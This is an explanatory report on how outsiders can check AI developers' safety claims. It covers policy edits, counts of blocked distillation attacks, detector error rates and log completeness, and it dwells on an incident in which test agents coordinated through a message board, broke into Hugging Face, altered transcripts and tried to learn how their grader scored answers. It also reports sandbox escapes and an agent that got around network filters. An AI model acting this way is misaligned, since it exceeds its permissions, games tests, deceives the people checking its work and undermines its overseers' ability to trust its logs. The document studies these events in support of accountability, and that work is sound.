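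Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require it to. Version 2.2 had opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment is a good starting point for checking whether the rewrite weakened the policy. Its replacement would be in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

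A rule's effect can also change over time even if its wording doesn't. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to add required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently for long periods, which the model had not demonstrated. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) noted that the dispute resurfaced in July because the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated independently for days. On OpenAI's interpretation, the unchanged rule could require safeguards for those models even though it did not for GPT-5.3-Codex.

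Finally, an outsider can check whether a rule came before or after the event it supposedly handled. OpenAI told reporters, according to Axios, that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but its own post describes some of them as beginning immediately afterwards. The wider monitoring also came after the breach. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every run in which models used tools, and The Next Web reported that the model that escaped was never monitored.

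OpenAI later said retrospective tests showed that the safeguards it was already using for its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had adequate safeguards in July but ran the evaluation without them. Stronger safeguards would not fix that problem unless the rules also required researchers to use them, or something equally effective, during evaluations. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's tests.

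### Backdating and silent edits

*Backdating* a rule means giving it a date earlier than the true one. A *silent edit* changes a published text without a new version number or any notice. Public archives are fairly useful for detecting silent edits, but much less useful for detecting backdating.

An archive saves copies of a page at known times, so if two copies differ, the page changed in between. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, also publishes a *hash* of each copy, a string of characters computed from the copy's contents that almost certainly changes if they do. The hashes for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page differed between August 11 and August 19, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its rewrite. But the only change that ConductAtlas described was in a list of suggested articles, where a post about ChatGPT for teenagers replaced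 an older one. When hashes differ, a reader still has to compare the copies to find out whether the protocol changed.

Archives can date an edit only to the period between two copies. ConductAtlas had copies of OpenAI's safety page from June 2 and August 19, a gap of 11 weeks. The later copy featured OpenAI's August 18 post, so OpenAI must have added that link no more than a day or so before the copy was made. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework disappeared from the featured documents at some point in those 11 weeks. OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra on September 1, so its disappearance from the page did not mean that the company had withdrawn it.

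An archive will miss an edit that the company reverses before the archive saves its next copy. It may also miss a change to a PDF if it saves only the page that links to the PDF, and it can't save internal rules.

Backdating is harder to detect because a rule can be in force before it is public. Suppose a company posts a rule on September 1 and marks it "effective July 1". If an archived copy of the page from August lacks the rule, the company had not yet published it there, but it could reply that its staff had been following the rule since July. Anthropic disclosed that it released its policy on reporting violations internally in February and posted it in March. That policy would look the same in an archive as a backdated one.

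Changes in a public software repository can also be backdated. OpenAI logs changes to its Model Spec on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Git, the software that records the changes, normally takes their dates from the author's computer, and the author can set them to any day. A copy that an outsider saved at the time is better evidence. So are emails telling staff about a new rule, if an auditor can get them from a system that the people who wrote the rule can't edit. A company could also get a cryptographic timestamp when it adopts a rule, which would later prove that the text existed by that date without making it public in the meantime.

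## Why is a count of blocked attacks hard to check?

A count of blocked attacks is hard to check because outsiders rarely have anything to compare it with. The developer decides what counts as one attack, builds the detector and usually keeps the only list of blocked attacks.

### What counts as one attack

Suppose one group sends a developer 500 hostile requests from each of 40 internet addresses. The developer could truthfully report 1 campaign, 40 sources or 20,000 requests. If the group spreads the same 20,000 requests over 400 addresses the next month, the count of sources rises tenfold although the number of requests hasn't changed.

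Most of the attack figures that AI developers have published concern *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models but object when a rival does so without permission. Rivals most want a model's hidden reasoning, which it writes out before it answers.

Developers count these attacks in different units. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in one campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic counts "exchanges" with Claude and attributes more than 150,000 to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its total for DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, was more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn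 of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In September 2026, Anthropic added that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI counted requests and users for July 24 and 25.

| Activity | Requests or exchanges | Accounts or users | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese developers using Claude | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
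| Moonshot's ten-day relay to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Extraction attempts on OpenAI's models, July 24–25 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Just under 4 |

The activity in the top row involved about six times as many accounts as the activity in the bottom row, and a thousand times as many requests. The rows also cover different lengths of time, so neither comparison is much evidence of which developer faced the more determined attackers.

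Even within one campaign, the count depends on how far the investigators look. The Tribune reported that after finding the 4,000 users, OpenAI traced related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000. OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators belonged to a single group, so it could not give a firm number of campaigns either.

None of these units measures damage. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because training on another model's outputs sometimes makes the new model worse. In OpenAI's tests with its own models, a model trained on exact reasoning usually did better at first than one trained on summaries, but after further training it stayed ahead only with the largest computing budget tested, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*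 (2026).

Whether a request is an attack can be a matter of judgement. The 300,000 requests that Moonshot relayed came from its customers, and many may have been ordinary questions. An auditor who read only the text might find nothing hostile in them. Anthropic bases its case on who forwarded the requests and what they did with the answers. It says it attributes campaigns using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same actors.

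Definitions of an attack also differ. Anthropic describes distillation attacks as "covert, industrial-scale campaigns", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI's definition requires "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning, which could include a small operation that Anthropic's excludes. China's Ministry of Commerce said in September that the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. An auditor who confirmed that the requests arrived would still have to take a position on this dispute before calling them attacks.

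A count of "blocked" attacks may also include some that succeeded. OpenAI described the 16,000 requests it reported as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", so some may have succeeded. The campaign began on July 1 and OpenAI had fully disrupted it by July 28, so the attackers had up to four weeks to try.

A developer can also detect a violation promptly and fail to stop it. On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's models got around network filters during training. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A count of blocked violations should therefore exclude this episode, although it was detected.

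### Why a tally can rise

Suppose a developer reports blocking 1,000 attacks in June and 2,000 in July. Attempts may have risen from 2,000 to 4,000 while the detector caught half of them each month. Or attempts may have stayed at 2,000 while an upgrade raised the detection rate from 50 to 100 percent.

The developer may also have lowered its threshold. Many detectors give each request a suspicion score, and the developer decides how high a score must be to count as an attack. If it starts counting scores above 70 instead of 90, the tally will rise even if the attacks and the scoring stay the same. Some of the newly counted requests will probably be real attacks that the old threshold missed, and others will come from innocent customers.

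OpenAI's published figures are consistent with all of these explanations. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's weekly actions against accounts increased significantly over the summer of 2026. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for related networks of accounts in response to the July campaign. Attackers may well have become more active, but the expanded monitoring would have caught more accounts even if they hadn't.

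OKDIARIO reported that when OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts, so one decision could add thousands of accounts to a single week's count. This may partly explain why the weekly count ranges from thousands to tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI may also act in a different week from the attack. If the people behind a banned account open new ones, the same few attackers can be counted many times.

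If the developer has kept the traffic from both months, an auditor could separate these explanations by running the same version of the detector, with the same threshold, on all of it. If July's detector finds 1,900 attacks in the June traffic, attackers were hardly more active in July. However, if attackers changed their methods between the two months, the same detector could have a different detection rate in each.

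### Success in tests and attacks in the world

On November 20, 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of figure, the share of attacks that succeeded in its own tests. In one test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. In a second test, they tried to recover reasoning from the current request, and their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

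These rates are easier to verify than a count of real attacks. OpenAI launched every attack in the tests, so it knows how many there were, and an auditor with access could repeat them. But real attacks may succeed at a different rate, because people who want the reasoning badly enough may invent methods that the automated attackers never tried.

The averages may also understate the risk from the most successful attacker model. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the tests were "black-box", meaning that the attackers could not see the model's inner workings, and that the results pool six attacker models. If each made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.2 percent could mean that five never succeeded and the sixth, which a real attacker would use, succeeded 1.2 percent of the time.

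A low success rate gives less protection against someone who can try many times. An attacker who wanted 1,000 pieces of hidden reasoning would need about 1,850 attempts at a 54 percent success rate and 500,000 at 0.2 percent. Anthropic has reported campaigns larger than that, with millions of exchanges. Developers therefore have a reason to make failed attempts expensive. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

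Anthropic's main figure measures real traffic. On October 12, 2026, the company said the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A *token* is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. If distillers had been extracting a billion tokens a month, they would now be extracting between 10 million and 100 million. The Straits Times does not say what period "before" refers to, and a company that used its worst month as the baseline would report a larger reduction.

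KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured the 90 to 99% reduction in attacks itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform. The attackers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic also says it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign starting, but acknowledges that it does not know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

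A more basic difficulty with counting extracted tokens is that Anthropic has to recognize an extraction before it can count it. If a distiller passes as an ordinary customer, the count falls just as it would if Anthropic had stopped the distiller. An auditor could look for this by using a different method to search a sample of the traffic that Anthropic classed as harmless.

### Dozens of incidents or tens of thousands

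Counts of misbehaviour by companies' own models raise the same problems with units and thresholds as counts of attacks by outsiders. On September 26, 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of such misbehaviour. OpenAI had just disclosed 53 cases of its agents posting ChatGPT users' images online and a handful of episodes involving government websites, which add up to only dozens.

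Both counts could be accurate. Mills's unnamed sources counted cases in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". Their total included both failed and successful attempts, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's 53 cases all involved images that reached the public internet. Those cases would presumably also meet the broader definition, in which case the tens of thousands include them.

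Most of the incidents in the larger number were not known to have caused real-world harm. But Mills also reported that they ranged in severity and were comparable to those OpenAI had recently disclosed, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them as mostly trivial.

It is unclear what even the small number counts. Mills wrote of 53 images, while Tom's Hardware wrote of 53 instances in which users' images were posted. One instance could involve several images. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as hundreds, since hundreds of agents took part.

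Many of the tens of thousands of incidents may be closer to alerts, because nobody has finished assessing them. OpenAI said its own review would take months, given its scale and "the need to assess each case", according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*. The total could fall if reviewers dismiss cases, but Mills's sources thought it could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

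The count also depends on how many tests a company runs. Mills reported that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At that scale, a problem in 2 percent of 500,000 runs would amount to 10,000 cases. Someone who knows only the number of cases can't tell whether the model misbehaves often or the company has tested it a great deal.

A rate avoids that problem, but it depends on the conditions of the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported that the model tried to escape its *sandbox*, a closed test environment, in 1.5 percent of runs. According to Mills, Anthropic emphasized that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping.

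Multiplying 1.5 percent by all of Anthropic's test runs would give a meaningless number of escape attempts, because ordinary tasks usually have a permitted solution. The rate also measures attempts, whether or not the model got out. A reader would need the number of runs to judge how precise the rate is. Three attempts in 200 runs and 150 in 10,000 both give 1.5 percent, but three in 200 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent.

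### How many flags are false alarms?

Anthropic reported that its distillation safeguards have a false positive rate of less than 0.1 percent. A *false positive rate* is normally the share of legitimate requests that a detector wrongly flags. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong, which may be much higher.

In a hypothetical example, a developer receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector catches 90 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other requests, producing 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. About 8 percent of the flagged requests are attacks, so if the developer published all 10,900 flags as "blocked attacks", it would overstate the number of attacks it caught about twelvefold.

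The share of flags that are correct rises sharply if attacks are more common. If 100,000 of the ten million requests were attacks, the same detector would produce 90,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so about 90 percent of its flags would be correct. The share also depends on how far below 0.1 percent the actual false-positive rate is. At 0.01 percent, the original example would have about 1,000 false flags instead of 10,000.

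The calculation assumes that the false positive rate from testing also holds for live traffic. It may not, because false positives tend to cluster. One company whose software sends the same odd prompt thousands of times a day could generate most of them, and a test on typical traffic might not include such a customer. The calculation also assumes that the rate is per request. If 0.1 percent of accounts or conversations were wrongly flagged instead, the number of false positives would be different.

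A count of banned accounts may be more reliable than a count of flagged requests. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic links accounts through similar wording, payment methods and the timing of requests. An innocent customer might trigger one of these signals but is less likely to trigger several. Mistakes can still cost legitimate users money, because Anthropic charges for some blocked requests.

An auditor can test for false alarms with fairly little work by rereading a random sample of flags. In the first illustration, a sample of 200 would contain only about 17 real attacks, so the auditor would quickly see that the published count was far too high. Requests like those that Moonshot relayed would be harder to judge, because the text alone may not be enough.

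### Estimating missed attacks by planting some

An auditor can't find the attacks a detector missed by rereading what it flagged, but can estimate how many it missed by planting attacks and checking how many it catches. Planting break-ins in transcripts can test a transcript search in the same way.

Suppose the detector catches 150 of 200 planted attacks, a detection rate of 75 percent, and the developer reports blocking 9,000 other attacks over the same period. Dividing 9,000 by 0.75 suggests about 12,000 attempts, of which about 3,000 got through. Because the auditor planted only 200 attacks, the true detection rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 81 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That puts the number of attempts between roughly 11,100 and 13,000.

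The range accounts only for chance in which planted attacks the detector caught. It assumes that all 9,000 blocks were real attacks. If a tenth were false alarms, the estimate would fall to 10,800 attempts, which is outside the range.

It also assumes that the 200 planted attacks were separate tests of the detector. If the auditor used 20 techniques and made ten slight variations of each, the detector might catch all ten variations of a technique or none of them. The 200 attacks would then amount to only 20 tests, and the range would widen to about 9,600 to 16,100.

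The assumption most likely to fail is that real attacks resemble planted ones. If the detector catches 75 percent of the planted attacks but only 30 percent of the real ones, 9,000 blocks would mean 30,000 attempts, not 12,000. Planting 2,000 attacks instead of 200 would narrow the range of uncertainty around the 12,000 estimate, but it wouldn't move the estimate closer to 30,000.

Real attacks may well differ from planted ones, because attackers can try different methods until one works and then use only that one. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said it had seen attempts to extract reasoning "in novel ways" while the July campaign was under way. Independent researchers also reported related weaknesses, which OpenAI confirmed. An auditor who had prepared planted attacks in June from techniques the company already knew would probably have left these out.

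Automated attackers that adapt to the model's responses, like those in OpenAI's November tests, should resemble real attackers more closely than a fixed list of attacks does. An auditor could also ask outside specialists to design the attacks and keep the designs from the developer until the test is over. Neither method can guarantee that the planted attacks include the new ones that real attackers will devise.

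### Comparing two detectors

A method called *capture-recapture* can estimate the number of missed attacks without planting any. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked. If half the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

For attacks, two detectors replace the two catches. In a third invented example, one detector finds 600 attacks, another finds 500, and 300 are on both lists. The second detector found 300 of the first one's 600, or half. If it also finds half of all attacks, its 500 are half of the total, so the total is 1,000. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000.

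Together, the detectors found 800 different attacks, which is 600 plus 500 minus the 300 that both found. The estimated total is about 1,000, so neither detector found about 200 of them. Allowing only for chance error, the total is between roughly 950 and 1,050, so the estimate looks quite precise.

This precision is misleading if the detectors share a blind spot. Suppose both read only English text, and another 1,000 attacks are in other languages. The two lists and their overlap would not change, so the estimate would still be 1,000, although the true total would be 2,000. A milder version of the problem arises when some attacks are easy for both detectors to catch and others are hard for both. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low.

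The estimate can also be too high. If the first detector blocks an attack before the second can examine it, fewer attacks will appear in both records. If the overlap were 100 instead of 300, the formula would give 3,000. The two systems may also record the same attack under different names or times. If staff fail to match 100 of the 300 shared attacks, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

False alarms also distort the estimate. Suppose 100 of the first detector's 600 flags and 100 of the second detector's 500 were false, and no false alarm was on both lists. The corrected estimate would be 500 × 400 / 300, or about 667 attacks. The detectors would have missed only about 67 attacks, a third of the number first estimated. An auditor therefore has to check both lists for false alarms before comparing them.

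Two AI companies could not serve as the two detectors for a count of attacks, because each sees only the attacks on its own platform. Some attackers target both, so the companies could at best compare lists of attackers. Those lists would not be independent, because OpenAI shares signs of attack with other model providers and Anthropic has used reports from industry partners to help attribute campaigns. If one company finds an attacker because another gave it a tip, the overlap grows and the estimated number of unseen attackers shrinks.

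Within one company, an auditor would do better to choose detectors that rely on different evidence. One might examine the text of requests, and the other only payment records and the timing of sign-ups. The second might then catch an attacker who disguises the wording of requests but pays for hundreds of accounts with the same card. Both would still miss an attack that left no trace in the logs.

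## How can the logs behind a figure be incomplete or wrong?

An attack can be missing from a company's logs even if nobody tried to hide it. For an attack to be counted in a published figure, a system has to record it with the right time, the company has to keep the record, and an analyst has to find and understand it. Readers can't tell from the figure alone whether all of this happened.

### From the act to the published number

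Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to copy a file of model weights, and the company later publishes a count of intrusions. The record of the theft can disappear or change its meaning at any of seven steps.

| Step | What can go wrong | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| The storage system writes a record | Nobody turned on logging for that system | The theft never reaches the count |
| The system decides what to save | It saves one record in a hundred to cut costs | A brief theft probably leaves nothing |
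| The system adds the time | Its clock is wrong or uses another time zone | The theft falls in the wrong month |
| The company stores the record | The retention period ends before anyone looks | Nobody can count the theft or recheck it |
| The company deletes customer data for privacy | The deleted data included the intruder's requests | A total may survive without its evidence |
| An analyst searches the logs | The query leaves out one system | The theft is in the logs but not in the count |
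| An analyst classifies what the search found | The analyst takes the intruder for an engineer at work | The theft counts as an ordinary event |

Small losses add up. If each of seven steps lost or misplaced 5 percent of the records, independently of the others, only about 70 percent would reach the published figure correctly.

Official guidance deals mainly with the earlier steps. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) is a draft NIST playbook to help organizations plan their log management. *Log Management* (NIST, 2023) describes the aim as making sure organizations "have the log data they need", and also mentions keeping records for the required period. The draft playbook does not cover how to use the data, so it offers little help with a bad query or a wrong classification. NIST still lists it as a draft, and its last finalized logging guide dates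 from 2006.

Saving only a sample of log records distorts counts of rare events the most. A company that saves 1 percent of its records can multiply by 100 to get a good estimate of its daily logins. But an intrusion that produces ten records has about a 90 percent chance of leaving none in the sample.

An incident can be counted in the wrong quarter even when the log's timestamps are accurate. Many servers record time in UTC, which is seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer. A break-in there at 6 p.m. on June 30 would appear in the log at 1 a.m. on July 1, and an analyst who forgot to convert the time would include it in the next quarter's figure.

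Retention periods matter because companies often find attacks late. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August. If it had deleted test transcripts after six months, the evidence would have been gone. Deletion for privacy is harder to avoid, because the requests that prove an attack may also contain a customer's private text. A company could delete the requests and keep the count, but an auditor could then confirm only what the company recorded at the time, not whether the requests were attacks.

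A company can have a record of an event and misjudge it, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about an agent probing machines inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using a shared software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

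The store crashed on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A count of incidents compiled on June 30 could easily have left this one out, although OpenAI had logged, flagged and investigated it.

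OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in the agents that its staff used for coding, and less closely in research jobs such as this test. After the breach, it began setting a common baseline for security monitoring across its research systems.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Three outside researchers then tried to reconstruct what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they published on August 26, 2026, is probably the best public test so far of how much outsiders can learn from a developer's logs.

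The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI set the scope as June 26 to July 13, although virtually all the transcripts the investigators read came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the exercises had contributed. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation.

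The investigators originally had two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they had more data each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | The full board arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts held a minority of the attack |
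| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Little time to study the new transcripts |

The 1.2 million entries and the 70,000 messages and files are the same material counted in different units, because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments and each fragment made a separate entry. When the investigators later identified messages from the transcripts instead, they got about 110,000, partly because that method also counted messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

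### How the investigators found the missing transcripts

The investigators could check the transcripts against the message board. If the transcripts were complete, each message on the board should have been traceable to the transcript in which it was written. Auditors perform the same forward test with shipping documents.

On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It also repeated the test with 2,000 messages, which it narrowed to about 300 that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25 percent of those to an author and, allowing for authors the search had missed, estimated that roughly 30 percent had an author in the transcripts.

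A sample of 15 authors was large enough to reveal the problem but too small to measure it precisely. Finding three of the 15 is consistent with a true share of about 4 to 48 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Even at 48 percent, most of the attack would have been missing.

The gap arose because OpenAI had selected transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and so missed many agents that had taken part. For the third visit, it ran a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's location and the prefix that agents used for messages. This search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the earlier set.

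The investigators then repeated their test with 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, but could not explain the last one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the board's messages. They could have got this result by chance even if the true share were only about 95 percent, so their estimate is good but slightly less certain than it sounds.

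This test could not find an agent that attacked Hugging Face by itself and never posted on the board, because there would have been no message to trace. The simpler search would have missed it too. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the published analysis covers only those that used the board at some point.

### What was still missing

Besides posting on the board, agents left messages in other parts of the same software store and shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the board contained at least 95 percent of the unauthorized communication within the store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Their searches suggested that the outside channels carried only a small part of the traffic.

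Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, so the investigators estimated that they covered a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board. When the system reset an agent's working environment, it erased the latest part of the transcript along with the agent's memory of it. One agent saw its own messages on the board and noted that it didn't remember sending them. Other transcripts ended too soon. One message appeared on the board two hours after its likely author's transcript stopped.

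The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct quickly enough. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test these estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

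These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test favoured stretches with many of them. Errors in the estimated times can put events in the wrong order. One search found an act of tampering that seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators suspected that a time was wrong or a transcript was out of order.

The copy of the board may not have been intact either. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the store, and OpenAI made the copy on July 20. In the transcripts, the investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They considered a significant alteration unlikely but could not rule it out, because they had no transcripts from July 19.

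### AI agents read most of the material

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*. Even at one million tokens each, a person working full time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts. The investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check properly.

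Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In August, Greenblatt described the output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

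The AI readers also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI that summarized this did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second AI, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

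This bias has little effect on the number of messages or the dates of the transcripts, but it could easily distort an account of why agents acted as they did or how often they tried to deceive people. The investigators reported that agents rarely seemed interested in hiding from humans, but warned that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thought that would probably change with future models. A future team could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to models from several developers and planting known cases to see which ones each model finds. Both steps take time, and the investigators said even their own investigation would have been "completely infeasible"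 by hand in six days.

### When the subject can write to the log

Agents had falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined. The changes they detected were small and obvious. The investigators thought they would have seen some intermediate cases if agents had managed anything much more ambitious. This is reasonable, but a perfect falsification would look like an ordinary transcript.

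A log is weak evidence about any person or AI agent that can write to it. An access log provides little evidence about an administrator who can edit it, and a security team's own calendar is poor proof that the team carried out its sweeps. The same records may still be good evidence about people who could not change them.

Entries that incriminate their author also keep much of their value as evidence, since people who falsify records usually want to look better. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that an action was outside their task and then took it anyway, and the investigators found no sign that the agents had tried to alter this reasoning to fool the test's scoring system. A lack of incriminating entries is much weaker evidence of good conduct. To rely on it, an auditor needs a record that the subject could not reach, such as another company's server logs, or at least a tamper-evident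 log, which would expose later changes.

OpenAI says in its report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors "ultimately see", but the investigators found altered passages in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors used a different record, though the investigators guessed that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like the ones they received. Anyone assessing OpenAI's monitoring would need to know which record its monitors read.

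### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to mark each removal, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had cut nothing else important to their conclusions.

That statement is useful because it comes from people who saw the full text, but readers still can't check some of the results. OpenAI removed details of how its internal research model was trained and used. It also removed the method for estimating how long each reset had lasted, which one estimate of the missing activity relied on. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

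OpenAI influenced the report's redactions, and the investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls. They took no payment apart from the computing credit, and they stand by their substantive conclusions. The report's counts and stated limits are probably more trustworthy than its tone.

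### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. It covers a longer period, from April 20, when agents are first known to have written a file to the software store, to the company's response in July. The investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings". OpenAI does not say there what the advisers concluded, which findings they tested, what records they saw or whether they disagreed with anything. It adds that experts including CrowdStrike were hired to assist its outside lawyers, and that its own safety group and a board committee reviewed the investigation. These statements don't show that any particular number in the report was independently confirmed.

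The two reports agree on much of the timing. Both say agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of July 10 and ran their first commands on the company's servers the following afternoon. This agreement only modestly supports either account, since both teams worked from OpenAI's records. Hugging Face provides more independent evidence. The company reported cutting off the attackers on July 13, which matches what the investigators saw in the transcripts.

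The reports differ about the motive for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The outsiders had less time and data than OpenAI, but their explanation of the motive is more detailed and accounts better for what the agents did next.

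OpenAI's report also leaves out evidence that could help others assess it. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the exact prompt researchers gave the agents and contains no code. Hugging Face's report included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

### Too narrow, or a good precedent?

Critics thought OpenAI had controlled too much of the investigation. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study". The Indian Express wrote that the company had dictated the terms, limited the scope to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers in for only a few days. The official dates covered more than two weeks, but the Indian Express's criticism fairly describes the data.

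In late July, METR had proposed that outside experts investigating serious incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators could do neither for the internal research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request each new set of data.

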